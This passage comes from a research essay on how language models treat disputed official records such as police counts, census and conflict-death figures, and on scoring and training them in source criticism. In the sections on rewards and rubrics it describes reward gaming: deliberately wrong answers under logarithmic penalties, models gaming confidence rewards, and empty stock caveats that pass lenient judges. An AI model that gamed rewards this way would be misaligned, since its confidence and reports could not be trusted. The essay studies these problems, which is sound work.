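Critics object that these assistants combine finding documents with interpreting them. A historian would choose among the documents and ask who wrote each one, for whom, and what is missing, whereas the user of an assistant gets a finished paragraph. According to a 2024 account, Archibot drew on about 75,000 checked files out of 1.5 million and used no more than ten for each answer. Users may assume that the answer reflects the whole archive. One commenter on the launch welcomed the tool as unfiltered history, although both the archive and the answers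 are filtered.

The objection is plausible, but it is based on the tools' wording and public comments, not on measurements of what users come to believe. The critics accept that assistants are useful for finding documents, and they would like archives to describe the answers as summaries of particular files.

*HistoRAG* (Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann, 2026) presents a system that separates finding passages from interpreting them. The user describes a topic, and the system divides the period into equal intervals and retrieves the same number of passages from each. A language model scores each passage for relevance and gives its reasons. The user must then choose which passages to keep before asking a model to interpret them.

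Researchers tested how changes in vocabulary affect search, using 102,189 articles published in the German magazine *Der Spiegel* between 1950 and 1979. An ordinary search using 1970s words for computers returned 50 passages, none of them from the 1950s, when writers used words such as *Elektronenhirn* ("electronic brain"). Combining the vocabulary of all three decades helped, but only 4.2% of the results came from 1950 to 1954, which account for 10.9% of the archive. A search of police files for "domestic violence" may likewise miss older cases that officers described in other words, and a model's summary of the results could make it seem that such violence used to be rare.

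Retrieving the same number of passages from each period solves this problem, but the system then returns its quota even for years when hardly anyone discussed the subject, so the number of passages no longer shows how common the subject was. The relevance scores help remove poor matches. Four models ranked 30 letters from readers in nearly the same order, though one never gave a score below 5 out of 10. Their agreement is only weak evidence that the ranking is right, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The scores measure whether a passage is relevant to the question, not whether its author was reliable, so users still have to do the source criticism themselves.

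The user also needs that skill at the interpretation stage. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann checked several details in the models' summaries and found them accurate, but the models took *Rationalisierung* ("rationalisation") to mean only automation or the loss of jobs to machines. For readers in the 1950s, the word also recalled an industrial movement of the Weimar years.

These tests show that the design affects which sources a user sees. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann have not yet tested whether it leads to better history when working historians use it, and historians might click through the extra step. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of historians the same question and archive but different designs, then counting how often each group reports a document's claim as fact.

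## Measuring calibration when the official figure is disputed

A historian can check a model's summary of a document against the document itself, but needs to know what happened to check whether the model is too sure that the document is right. Often the disputed record is the only account available for that comparison.

The Brier score, a standard way to score stated probabilities, shows how misleading that key can be:

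Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false, and lower scores are better. At the invented police station, a man recorded as "without injury" had a 70% chance of being uninjured. In an example with 100 such entries, 70 of the men are uninjured. One model answers 70% each time, and another is always certain.

| Stated chance that the man was uninjured | Average score with the police log as key | Average score with the truth as key |
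|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Scoring against the log ranks the worse model first. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by stating its actual probability for what the answer key contains. Here the key contains the officer's entries, so when an entry is "without injury", a model scores best by giving "without injury" a probability of 100%, even if someone was injured. A developer who used this score as a training reward would train the model to treat the log as correct.

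### World Bank and survey figures as keys

Learn2Discern, the benchmark in which news outlets contradict a model's first answer, takes many of its correct answers from the World Bank and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Ashkinaze and colleagues chose two World Bank indicators in each of 20 categories and wrote a question for every country and year with data. A first answer counts as correct only if it matches the answer key almost exactly, though looser tolerances gave similar results.

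Figures from sources like these differ in how safe they are as keys:

| Figure | Exact as a record of | Remaining error as a measure of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Official exchange rate | The rate the authorities set | Very little, unless people trade at another rate |
| Share of Americans who hold an opinion | What the respondents answered | Sampling, wording and refusals |
| Pupils per teacher | What the education ministry reported | Teachers who exist only on the payroll, pupils who have left |
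| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | What a statistical model estimated | Missing death records and the model's assumptions |

If 40% of 1,500 survey respondents choose an answer, the share among all Americans is probably between 37.5% and 42.5%. A model that answers 41% would be marked wrong if the answer key used the survey's 40%, but its answer might be closer to the true share.

Models were 93% more accurate on rich OECD countries than on other countries. They probably have less information about poorer countries, but official figures from those countries also tend to be less accurate, so errors in the answer key may explain some of the gap. These errors matter little for Learn2Discern's main results because most of its false claims are wrong by a factor of two or three. They would matter more in a test of calibration, where a model's stated range could be narrower than the error in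 the answer key.

An answer key can also settle disputes with a fixed rule. The fact-checkers for *NewsBench* mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and otherwise mark it true, even if people legitimately disagree about it. Under that rule, "the police manipulated the figures" and "the police did not manipulate the figures" could both count as true. This keeps models from being unfairly marked wrong, but it also means that a model would not be penalized for stating either claim with certainty.

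### What the agency reported and what happened

"How many burglaries did the police record?" and "How many burglaries were there?" need different answer keys. A tester can score the first exactly if the question includes a date. The FBI first reported that violent crime fell by 2.1% in 2022 and later revised this to a 4.5% rise, so the correct answer depends on when someone asks. The New York Police Department describes its published tables as a snapshot on a stated date for the same reason.

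*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on figures that agencies had not yet released, so no model could have memorised the answers. Four models with web search predicted 16 American economic indicators every hour until each official release. The main score measures how well the predictions would have forecast the stock market's reaction, with the professional economists' consensus set at zero. GPT-5 scored 0.004, effectively tying with the consensus. The announced number is the right answer key for this test because traders react to it.

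The test also revealed overconfidence without requiring stated probabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5, used alone in a later round, departed from the consensus by 0.97 on average, compared with 0.62 for the official figures. It got the direction right only 38% of the time. A team of agents built on the same model departed by 0.26, got the direction right 54% of the time and scored slightly better than the consensus.

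When Zhao and colleagues let the models continue after a release, the models' answers moved to the official figure. That is correct for a question about what the agency reported, but for a question about the economy itself, whether it is correct depends on how much the figure is likely to be revised. According to *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), American agencies revise each payroll figure about 13 times on average and each GDP figure about 10 times. Revisions to consumer-price inflation have a standard deviation of only 0.10 percentage points, compared with 4.51 for GDP, though changes of method may account for some of that. A model can therefore treat the first inflation figure as nearly certain, but it should give a wide range for GDP growth.

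### Bounds on the true number

For the question of what happened, a tester may have no exact key but still have bounds, the lowest and highest true numbers that fit the evidence. Suppose police recorded 4,000 crimes, the reporting rate is between 40% and 60%, and the recording rate is between 75% and 95%. Dividing the count by both rates gives:

lowest = 4,000 / (0.60 × 0.95) ≈ 7,000

highest = 4,000 / (0.40 × 0.75) ≈ 13,300

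The bounds do not show that 10,000 is more likely than 8,000, and they are reliable only if the two ranges are. If victims who avoid the police also avoid telling interviewers, the reporting rate could be below 40% and the true number above 13,300.

A victim survey would narrow the bounds more than an audit would. A survey that fixed the reporting rate at 50% would narrow them to about 8,400 and 10,700, while an audit that fixed the recording rate at 85% would narrow them to about 7,800 and 11,800.

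A tester with these bounds can reject an answer of 4,000 without knowing the true number, but cannot choose between 9,000 and 11,000.

### Scoring a range

When a model answers with a range, the tester can use the interval score, where lower is again better:

interval score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance from the range to the truth

The distance is zero if the truth is inside the range. α is the share of cases in which the range may miss. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, and each crime between the true count and the nearest end of the range adds 20 points. If there were really 10,000 crimes, a narrow range of 3,800 to 4,200 would score 400 + 20 × 5,800 = 116,400. A wide range of 7,000 to 13,300 contains the truth, so its score would be its width, 6,300.

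| 90% range | Police count of 4,000 as key | Truth is 10,000 | Truth is 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800–4,200 | 400 | 116,400 | 166,400 |
| 8,500–11,500 | 93,000 | 3,000 | 23,000 |
| 7,000–13,300 | 66,300 | 6,300 | 6,300 |

The range around the police count looks excellent if the police count is used as the answer key. But it scores worse than the widest range for every possible true number within the bounds, so a tester can rank those two ranges without an answer key. The middle range beats the widest one only if the true number lies between about 8,300 and 11,700, and the bounds are not enough to determine whether it does.

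A single narrow range can be right by luck, so a test needs to cover many cities and years. Scoring the logarithm of the count would keep the largest cities from dominating the average score.

### New York's revised crime counts

Later revisions of the official figure provide a better answer key with almost no extra work. In *Reality Check*, Hall (2026) compared first and later counts of major crime in New York for 95 months from 2018 to 2025. The police had revised all 95 upward, by 2.7% on average. For February 2025, they first reported 7,821 major crimes and a year later reported 8,250.

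New York assigns each crime to the date someone reported it, so these changes come from reclassification, not from late reports. Hall, a retired police inspector, explains the mechanisms in Vital City (2026), and they differ by offence:

| Offence | Average revision | A common reason |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | +13.5% | A victim dies weeks later, or a medical examiner rules |
| Burglary | +5.0% | A shop had already banned the thief |
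| Felony assault | +4.4% | Medical records show a broken bone |
| Grand larceny | +2.2% | Evidence of card fraud arrives |
| Car theft | −1.0% | The city had towed the car |

A tester could give a model a first count and ask for a 90% range for the count a year later. For February 2025, a range of 7,750 to 7,900 would score 7,150, and one of 7,850 to 8,300 would score 450 (lower is better). Adding 3% to every count would be wrong for murder and usually for car theft, so the model would need to know how the police work to do well on every offence. The test should use months after the model's training ended, because both the first and later counts for older months are online.

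Revisions also test whether a model can interpret a trend. In March 2026 the police announced that major crime in February had fallen by about 8%, but they were comparing a first count with the revised count for February 2025. If the new count later grows by 5.5%, as the old one did, the fall will shrink to 3%. Lane (2026), in *Crime is mostly down in NYC*, found that after revision, a 3.4% fall announced for the second quarter of 2025 shrank to 0.5%, and an announced fall in subway crime for the first half of the year became a rise.

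The revised count still omits cases that were never recorded (the "dark figure"), and the department decides which categories to correct. The average revision was between 1.9% and 2.7% under earlier commissioners and is 4.7% under the current one. First counts may have become less accurate, or auditors may have become stricter.

### Audits, linked records and simulations

An audited sample gives only an estimate. If a reviewer rereads 200 reports and finds 20 in the wrong category, the true share could easily be between 6% and 14%, so a model that answers 12% may be right. It is better to ask the model how likely the reviewer is to change each report's category, because this gives 200 outcomes to score instead of one. The scores measure agreement with the reviewer, who has also seen only the report.

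Linked hospital files can settle individual cases, but the test then covers only people who went to hospital. A model calibrated on these cases would predict too many serious injuries among everyone else.

In a simulation, the tester knows everything that happened. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) simulates the daily lives of about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, and generates phone, bank, number-plate and government records from them. Sixteen models searched these records to answer 32 questions. A model gains 1 point for fully identifying the right person, loses 1 for naming a wrong person, and scores 0 for abstaining. Naming someone therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The models' instructions did not include the scoring rules but encouraged abstaining if the evidence was insufficient.

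Five of the tasks asked who had just carried out a shooting, bombing or abduction. In 80 attempts, models never named the right person. They named wrong people 53 times and nobody 27 times. Claude Opus 5.5 named wrong people in all five tasks, while GPT-6 Sol abstained in all five. GPT-6 Sol's caution was at least partly selective, since it answered 19 of the 32 questions and averaged 0.93 on them. GPT-6 Luna abstained 22 times but averaged only 0.47 on the questions it answered, so frequent abstention does not guarantee good calibration.

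Each model attempted each task once, and the scores show only whether its confidence should have been above or below 50%. That threshold is much too low for accusing someone of a shooting. A penalty of 9 points for a wrong name would raise it to 90%.

The larger gap for testing source criticism is that Kierston's records contain errors such as misread number plates, but no entries that a clerk changed to please a superior. In the three tasks that include a false story, a caller tells it and the records contradict it. A model could do well on these tasks by always believing records over people, which would be a bad rule for investigating a death in custody. Testers could simulate officers who downgrade assaults at a known rate, but a model might then learn patterns in the simulation rather than how real police behave. The answer key for a simulated case can also be wrong. In one task, a phone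 that was supposed to be abandoned kept making calls, and only nine models were tested on the corrected version.

Photographs can supply a known truth without simulation, because a satellite image taken before a disaster cannot show its damage. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on images of intact buildings. The models reported damage in 7.4% of images when the prompt named no place, 12.6% when it named the place, and 21.6% when it also gave the disaster's date. The effect of naming the place was about three times as large when models saw images from before and after the disaster, even though the second image should have made the answer clearer and left less reason to rely on background knowledge. The same design could test whether models overestimate death tolls in famous wars and underestimate them in obscure ones.

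### Death tolls in two languages

Asking a model the same question in several languages requires no answer key. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes and 50 Turkish ones. Its average figures were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. GPT-4 showed the same pattern in a smaller check. Newer models have since replaced both, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

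GPT-3.5's Arabic answers were well above the death tolls in Arabic news reports, which matched those of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a research database of conflict deaths. The model had probably substituted numbers from better-known attacks or running totals. Raising the Hebrew answers to match the Arabic ones would have made the model consistent but less accurate.

The Uppsala figures are estimates too. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) reports that the database gives a low, a best and a high figure for each event, but in 76% of events all three are the same because a trusted source gave only one number. A tester who used these figures as a range would treat the least-checked deaths as exactly known. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) asked forecasters to state their uncertainty about conflict deaths. That is the right kind of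 answer, but scoring it still requires an answer key that includes its own uncertainty.

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares language models with a simple regression at forecasting conflict and finds the regression about twice as good. It lists the coverage of ACLED, another conflict database, as a limitation, but argues that gaps in the data cannot explain the models' failure because they would make the regression fail equally often. That does not follow if the regression learned from the same database. It could have learned where ACLED tends to record or miss events, and it would then score higher than a language model that forecast the actual violence more accurately.

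### Why agreement between languages is not enough

If a model gives a death toll of 30 in Arabic and 20 in Hebrew, at least one answer is wrong, and the average error of the two is at least 5, half the gap between them. A tester can show this without knowing the true toll, provided the two questions mean the same thing. If both answers are 30, the comparison reveals no error, even if 12 people died and both answers are off by 18.

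Disagreement among answers about disputed history is hard to interpret. Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, gave 13 models 14 statements in Romanian, Hungarian, English and Russian. The models gave the same yes-or-no answer in all four runs 75% of the time in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. Answers in Russian were the most stable, but they were also the furthest from the overall consensus on two statements, one about Ceaușescu's early rule and one about the population of Roman Dacia.

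Cocu and colleagues conclude that models are unreliable judges of such disputes. The instability of the models' answers is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the prompt forbade "It depends". A model with a 93% chance of answering yes would give four identical answers only about 75% of the time. Some models also contradicted their yes-or-no answer when asked to rate the same statement from 1 to 10, which is stronger evidence of unreliability.

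Some of the statements have a usable answer key. For example, Hungarian answers often differed from the consensus on whether Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918. Hungary's 1910 census counted slightly more than half the population as Romanian speakers, although the government had reason to prefer a lower number. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether slightly more than half counts as "predominantly".

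*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Countries whose languages produced more pro-Russian answers also tended to give Ukraine less aid. Models may simply answer less decisively in languages with little training text, which would move the average towards zero.

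The statements are about framing, such as whether sanctions are justified, so these results cannot show which language gives the most accurate answers. Asking for casualty figures and ranges would be more informative, because a tester could compare the answers with bounds.

Models can also be consistent on questions that have no factual answer. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models how they would vote in Swiss referendums, and GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in four languages on 97.9% of them, compared with 50.0% for a Mistral model. GPT-5.4 is clearly more consistent, but that doesn't make it more accurate, because there is no correct vote.

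A shared bias can also make a model's answers consistent across languages. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gave models contradictory texts in two languages and counted the cases where a model followed the same text regardless of their order. When one text was Russian, Gemma-3-4B followed the other text 300 times and the Russian one 22 times, across all question languages. A model with this bias could give users in every language the same death toll by ignoring the Russian documents each time, even when a Russian hospital had the only accurate list.

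## Methods for training models in source criticism

No published study appears to have trained a language model specifically to reason from police, court or registry records. Developers would have to borrow methods from related tasks, such as answering questions from conflicting web pages or choosing which of several advisers to believe. Most of the methods below have some supporting evidence, but all of it comes from such tasks.

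### Source labels in pretraining

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model is usually trained on documents without source labels. A developer can label each document with its source, hoping the model will learn which labels indicate reliable text.

An early experiment in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) gives this idea some support. The researchers assigned random aliases to famous people, then fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small model from 2023, on statements matching aliases to people and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement carried one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, so if one matched "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. Statements with the other tag never agreed with the answers.

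The model then read new statements, each with one of the two tags, but without any questions. When tested, it treated the new statements with the truthful tag as true more often than those with the false tag, although nothing in the second round rewarded this. The difference was small but grew with model size.

The tags also taught the model something close to a single trust score. In a version where the tags were right only 95% of the time, false statements with the truthful tag influenced the model more than true statements with the false tag.

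This kind of training can also overstate the reliability of official records, because a source looks reliable when other documents agree with it, even if they are news articles that copied its figures. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead a model in the same way.

Later studies used real web addresses as labels, mainly to make training more efficient. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's address above its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched the average performance of one trained the usual way on 50% more text. But tests with scrambled addresses suggested that the labels mainly help a model group documents by source, which does not require judging their reliability. *URLs Help, Topics Guide*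 (2025) found that addresses sped up training but quality scores made no noticeable difference.

Labels can also do harm. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training? (2025)*, models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text they were reading when the prompt was short. This could affect answers about crime figures, since many people ask a chatbot about them in a single line.

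A more relevant use of labels is to teach a model that the same question has different answers in different places. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, labelled news articles with their web address, country and continent. They then tested models on questions such as which agency releases census numbers, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the country given. Their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of the pairs, compared with 21.4% for a model trained without labels. The gain is small, but models need this skill to interpret crime statistics, because "burglary" covers different acts in different countries.

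Other researchers have trained models to identify the sources of what they learned. Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues did this for individual documents in 2024, which they called source-aware training. *DebugLM (2026)* does it for whole datasets, because tracking every document would take too much computing power. A model trained this way might trace a death toll to a collection of news articles, but not to the ministry that issued the figure.

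None of these studies labelled documents by recording practice. A developer could try labelling each document with the recorder, the date and the counting rule, though someone would have to find those details for a very large number of documents.

### Credibility marks and track records

Fine-tuning can train a model to handle conflicting documents in its context. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024), an early example, describes about 15,000 training examples in which every document was labeled as high, medium or low credibility. The model learned to take these labels into account when answering.

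The marks came from a search tool's relevance scores. A prison's press release about a death in its own cells would score very highly for relevance whether or not it was true. Even with better marks, a model trained this way learns to follow marks but not how to assign them. The fine-tuning that Schuster and colleagues used against repetition has a similar limit, since it protects whatever preferences a model already has.

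A source's track record is better evidence of reliability than a mark. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to use the track records of other models, which they call peers. The model first sees only the peers' earlier answers and names the most reliable peer. It then answers a new question using the peers' answers to that question and its own notes from the first stage. Training rewards it separately for naming the right peer and for answering correctly.

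With this method, the small model Qwen 2.5-3B solved 81.1% of a set of mathematics problems and 89.2% of a set of programming problems. With ordinary training using the same information, it solved 73.0% and 75.7%.

Separating the stages was essential. When Zhou and colleagues added the reward for naming the reliable peer to ordinary one-stage training, the mathematics score fell to 62.2%. They think the model learned to pick a peer from clues in the new answers and ignored the history.

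In another test, the reliable peer suddenly gave a wrong answer and the unreliable one a right answer. Gemini 3 Flash, which used the two stages without extra training, lost more than 40 percentage points. So it did rely on track records, and it was badly misled when a good source was wrong. A reader who trusted the 1939 Soviet census because of the statisticians who ran the 1937 one would have made the same mistake.

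One of the test sets had only 40 questions, and some of the best scores came from an artificial setting in which one peer was always right. No public office is always right. Naming the most reliable peer also produces another single trust score, and Guan found that some models already trust a source on the causes of disease because it has a good record in river forecasting. For official records, the first stage should instead end with a description of the source's errors, such as "dates almost always right, injuries often left out".

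### Rewarding and imitating good uncertainty

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the program checks only whether the answer is right, a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. *Beyond Binary Rewards (2025)* adds a Brier penalty for badly judged confidence:

reward = correct − (stated confidence − correct)²

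Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.49 when it gives its confidence as 70% and 0.40 when it gives 100%.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* explains that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, gives a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, its honest best answer would earn about −0.30 on average under the logarithmic penalty, while an answer it knows to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would earn 0. Under the Brier penalty, the honest answer would earn 0.04 on average, more than the deliberately wrong one.

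*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration (2026)* credits the Brier method as the first to successfully teach a model to reason and judge its confidence at the same time. It also shows that models game some confidence rewards on practical datasets. A newer method, *RL-ARC (2026)*, also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning. All these rewards depend on an accurate answer key.

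A model can also learn by imitating a program that reasons correctly. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models recommend one of three flights to a simulated traveller over five rounds. The models had to infer the traveller's tastes from earlier choices. Some learned from examples that always recommended the flight the traveller chose. Others learned from the guesses of a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly, although many of those guesses were wrong. The table shows accuracy after the fifth round, compared with 33% for random guessing.

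| Model | No extra training | Trained on the true choices | Trained on the ideal reasoner's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The ideal reasoner itself scored 81%. Its guesses were probably better teaching material because they showed what the evidence supported at each point. An example that gives the true choice in the first round trains the model to give an answer it could not have worked out.

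*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the Gemma models more closely. The model trained on the ideal reasoner's guesses agreed with that reasoner 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true choices. When the first model disagreed with the reasoner, it tended to favour the reasoner's second choice over the third.

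This method is limited because someone has to calculate the ideal answer, which is easy for invented flights but usually impossible for a real police force, where nobody knows all the rates.

### Expert rubrics

Some tasks have no numerical answer, such as explaining why a guard's note deserves less trust than a pathologist's. For these, experts can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A second model then checks which criteria an answer meets, and the resulting score becomes the reward.

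There seems to be no published evidence yet that rubric training improves source criticism, though historians have written rubrics for testing that skill. The main risk is that a criterion rewards the wrong thing. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents (2026)* includes instructions for a judge that checks how a search program handles conflicting sources. The program passes if it mentions the conflict, even when it doesn't fully explain which source made which claim, so writing "sources differ on this point" could be enough to pass.

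The rubric in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer (2026)* is stricter. It distinguishes, as a historian would, between choosing a source with only a "token verification caveat" and giving reasons specific to the case.

### Retrieving the rules along with the figure

A developer could change what the model reads instead of changing the model itself. Whenever a search tool finds a crime figure, it could also fetch the counting rules, the latest audit and any notice of revision. When the rules change, the tool finds the new ones, so the developer doesn't have to retrain the model.

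Models may not make much use of the extra documents. In *ConflictScore (2026)*, gpt-oss-20b's score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19 when it assessed the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before rewriting its answers.

The documents can also mislead because the office being judged often writes them. A model that retrieved the Washington police's written orders, for example, would have concluded that the disbanded review unit was still checking crime reports.

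Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky's *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) offers the best evidence on whether describing a source's errors is enough. They simulated 480 people's daily lives for 30 days and generated five flawed sources about each person, including an optimistic planner, a self-report that exaggerates exercise and a device log with gaps. The simulation determined the right answer to every question.

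| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of the sources | about 69% |
| Best language model, by prompting alone | 70.0% |
| Best single source for each question | 77.3% |
| Statistical program with learned error tables | 80.3% |

An error table is an error model learned from examples. The majority vote did worse than the best single source because several sources can share a bias. Telling the language models in words how each source tends to err improved their accuracy by only 0.8 to 5.9 points.

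Reading difficulties explain little of the gap. When both systems received perfectly extracted data, GPT-5.4 scored 73.5% and the statistical program scored 82.3%. The comparison favours the program, though, because it had learned from thousands of answered questions about similar people, while the language models had at most a few examples. Yang and colleagues did not fine-tune a language model on the same examples. Doing so would show whether the gap comes from a lack of training.

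### Simulated recorders

Their simulation comes close to what a developer would need for official records. In a training set of simulated recorders, each item would be an invented public office with its own recording practice. A program would build an item in these steps:

1. It generates events, such as a year of burglaries in one district, and keeps the full list.
2. It decides which victims go to the police, using a reporting rate that can depend on the victim and the offence.
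3. It decides which reports the officers enter, using a recording rate.
4. It applies an incentive, such as a target that leads officers to enter some burglaries as thefts.
5. It applies a counting rule to produce the official log.
6. It writes documentation, such as a page of the manual, an audit or a memo from a commander.

The model receives the log and the documentation and estimates how many events took place. The program scores the estimate against the full list of events. Real records almost never come with such an exact answer key.

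The offices should differ in both the size and the direction of their errors. Some should benefit from high counts, for example because a grant depends on the number of cases. Some documentation should be vague, out of date or missing, because real documentation often is.

*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration (2026)*, a statistics paper, treats a recorded figure as the true figure plus a bias that is present only under certain conditions. It also uses other measurements, called proxies, that the bias does not affect. Training items could usefully include proxies, such as emergency lock repairs for burglary. Suppose a district has 500 recorded burglaries and 250 repairs in one year, then 360 and 250 in the year after a new commander arrives. The repairs suggest that burglary stayed level and that about 140 burglaries are missing from the log. In other items the proxy should fail, perhaps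 because the city has started paying for new locks, so that the model learns to check whether a proxy is reliable.

### One item from start to finish

Suppose the program generates 1,000 burgled homes in a district. Victims report 600 of them, and the police record 540. The commander has promised the mayor fewer burglaries, so officers record 108 of the 540 as thefts, leaving 432 homes recorded as burgled. The police count one burglary per building per night, and 72 of their entries cover two homes each, so the log shows 360 burglaries.

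The model receives the log and these documents:

- A page of the manual explains that break-ins at several homes in one building on the same night count as one burglary.
- An audit traced calls about 100 burgled homes. It found 72 entered as burglaries, 18 entered as thefts and 10 not entered at all.
- A survey found that 150 of 250 burgled households had told the police.
- A newspaper article reports that the district had 360 burglaries.

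The program requires a model to give both the number of burglaries the police recorded and the number of homes that were burgled. The first number is exactly 360, and a model loses points for changing it.

For the second question, a good reasoner starts from the log's individual entries, which cover 432 homes. The audit implies that 72% of reported burglaries reach the log as burglaries, and the survey that 60% of burglaries are reported:

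homes burgled = 432 / (0.72 × 0.60) = 1,000

The newspaper article adds no evidence because it copied the log. The audit and the survey are both small, so the model should give a 90% range of about 860 to 1,160.

The developer can use this item for reinforcement learning, rewarding the model's range with the interval score. Alternatively, the program could calculate the ideal range from the documents and the rates it used, and the developer could train the model to imitate that range, as in the flight experiment. The flight results favour imitation over training on the bare answer of 1,000, which would teach the model to state a precision that the documents do not support.

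### Why some offices must be accurate

If every simulated office hid crimes, a model could score well by tripling every figure. The training set therefore also needs offices that report crimes accurately but whose logs look the same.

Suppose a second district also logs 360 burglaries covering 432 homes. In this district, the city pays for new locks after any reported break-in, and 238 of 250 burgled households told the police. An audit found that the police had recorded 97 of 100 burglaries correctly. The program had generated 470 burgled homes. The table gives interval scores, where lower is better.

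| Strategy | 90% range | Score, 1,000 homes burgled | Score, 470 homes burgled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the log | 350–370 | 12,620 | 2,020 |
| Always suspect the police | 860–1,160 | 300 | 8,100 |
| Always give a very wide range | 360–1,200 | 840 | 840 |
| Read the documents | 860–1,160, then 450–490 | 300 | 40 |

The share of accurate offices affects which shortcut a model might learn. Constant trust scores better than constant suspicion only if more than about 67% of the offices are accurate, like the second district.

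*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) proves a general version of this for models that have to choose between a retrieved text and their own knowledge. The average score of any rule fixed in advance changes in a straight line with the share of reliable texts. The best possible score follows a curve that never falls below any of those lines. A fixed rule can therefore be best for some shares, but it stops being best once the share has moved far enough. When given the true share, the paper's system beat the best existing method at every mixture tested, by up to 26 points.

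A model trained on simulated offices may carry over the share of accurate offices it saw in training, and real users don't know the true share. Suppose half of the simulated offices were accurate, and the model gives a real office a 40% chance of being accurate after reading its vague manual. If 90% of real offices of that type are accurate, the model should multiply its odds by 9, which gives 86%. This adjustment works only if accurate and inaccurate offices produce the same kinds of documents in reality as in the simulation. It would fail, for example, if a dishonest office had a good press department that made its documents more convincing than those of simulated inaccurate offices.

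### Will it work on real offices?

Skills learned on invented offices may not carry over to real ones. In the flight experiment, models trained on flights also improved at recommending hotels and at shopping on a website with real products. This is encouraging, but those tasks all involve inferring one person's preferences. A real police manual is long, badly organised and sometimes wrong, while imitation manuals written by a language model may contain obvious clues.

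A developer can test for this first with simulated offices of a type left out of training, such as schools that record bullying, and then with real records that were later checked, such as New York's revised crime counts. The fairest comparison is with the same model before this training, given the same documents and a short instruction to consider how the source may be wrong. Such an instruction had a large effect on some models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. If the instruction works as well as the training, the simulated offices are not worth building.

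A second worry is that whoever writes the simulation chooses the recording practices, and so chooses which records a model learns to suspect. One developer might include many police forces that hide crimes but no tax offices that invent debts. Another might have every ministry of its own government keep accurate records. The best safeguard is to take the practices and their frequencies from published audits where these exist, and to publish the full list so that critics can object. Audits tend to follow complaints, though, so the error rates they report are probably higher than those in ordinary offices.

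Outsiders can also apply the symmetry test to the recorder instead of the figure, by giving the finished model the same log and documents under the names of different countries or agencies. The estimate should stay the same unless the model can cite information about the named agency that justifies a change.

### Stock caveats and the politics of rubrics

A model might also learn to add "official figures may be incomplete" to every answer. A judge that rewards any mention of a problem would reward this even if the model hadn't read the documents. The interval score is harder to game, since a model that gives a range of 350 to 370 for the first district scores 12,620 with or without the caveat.

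A very wide range is the numerical equivalent of a stock caveat. In the table, it scores far better than blind trust, so a model may settle on it early in training. It still scores worse than reading the documents (840 points against an average of 170, where lower is better), but the developer should check that the model's ranges narrow when the documentation is good.

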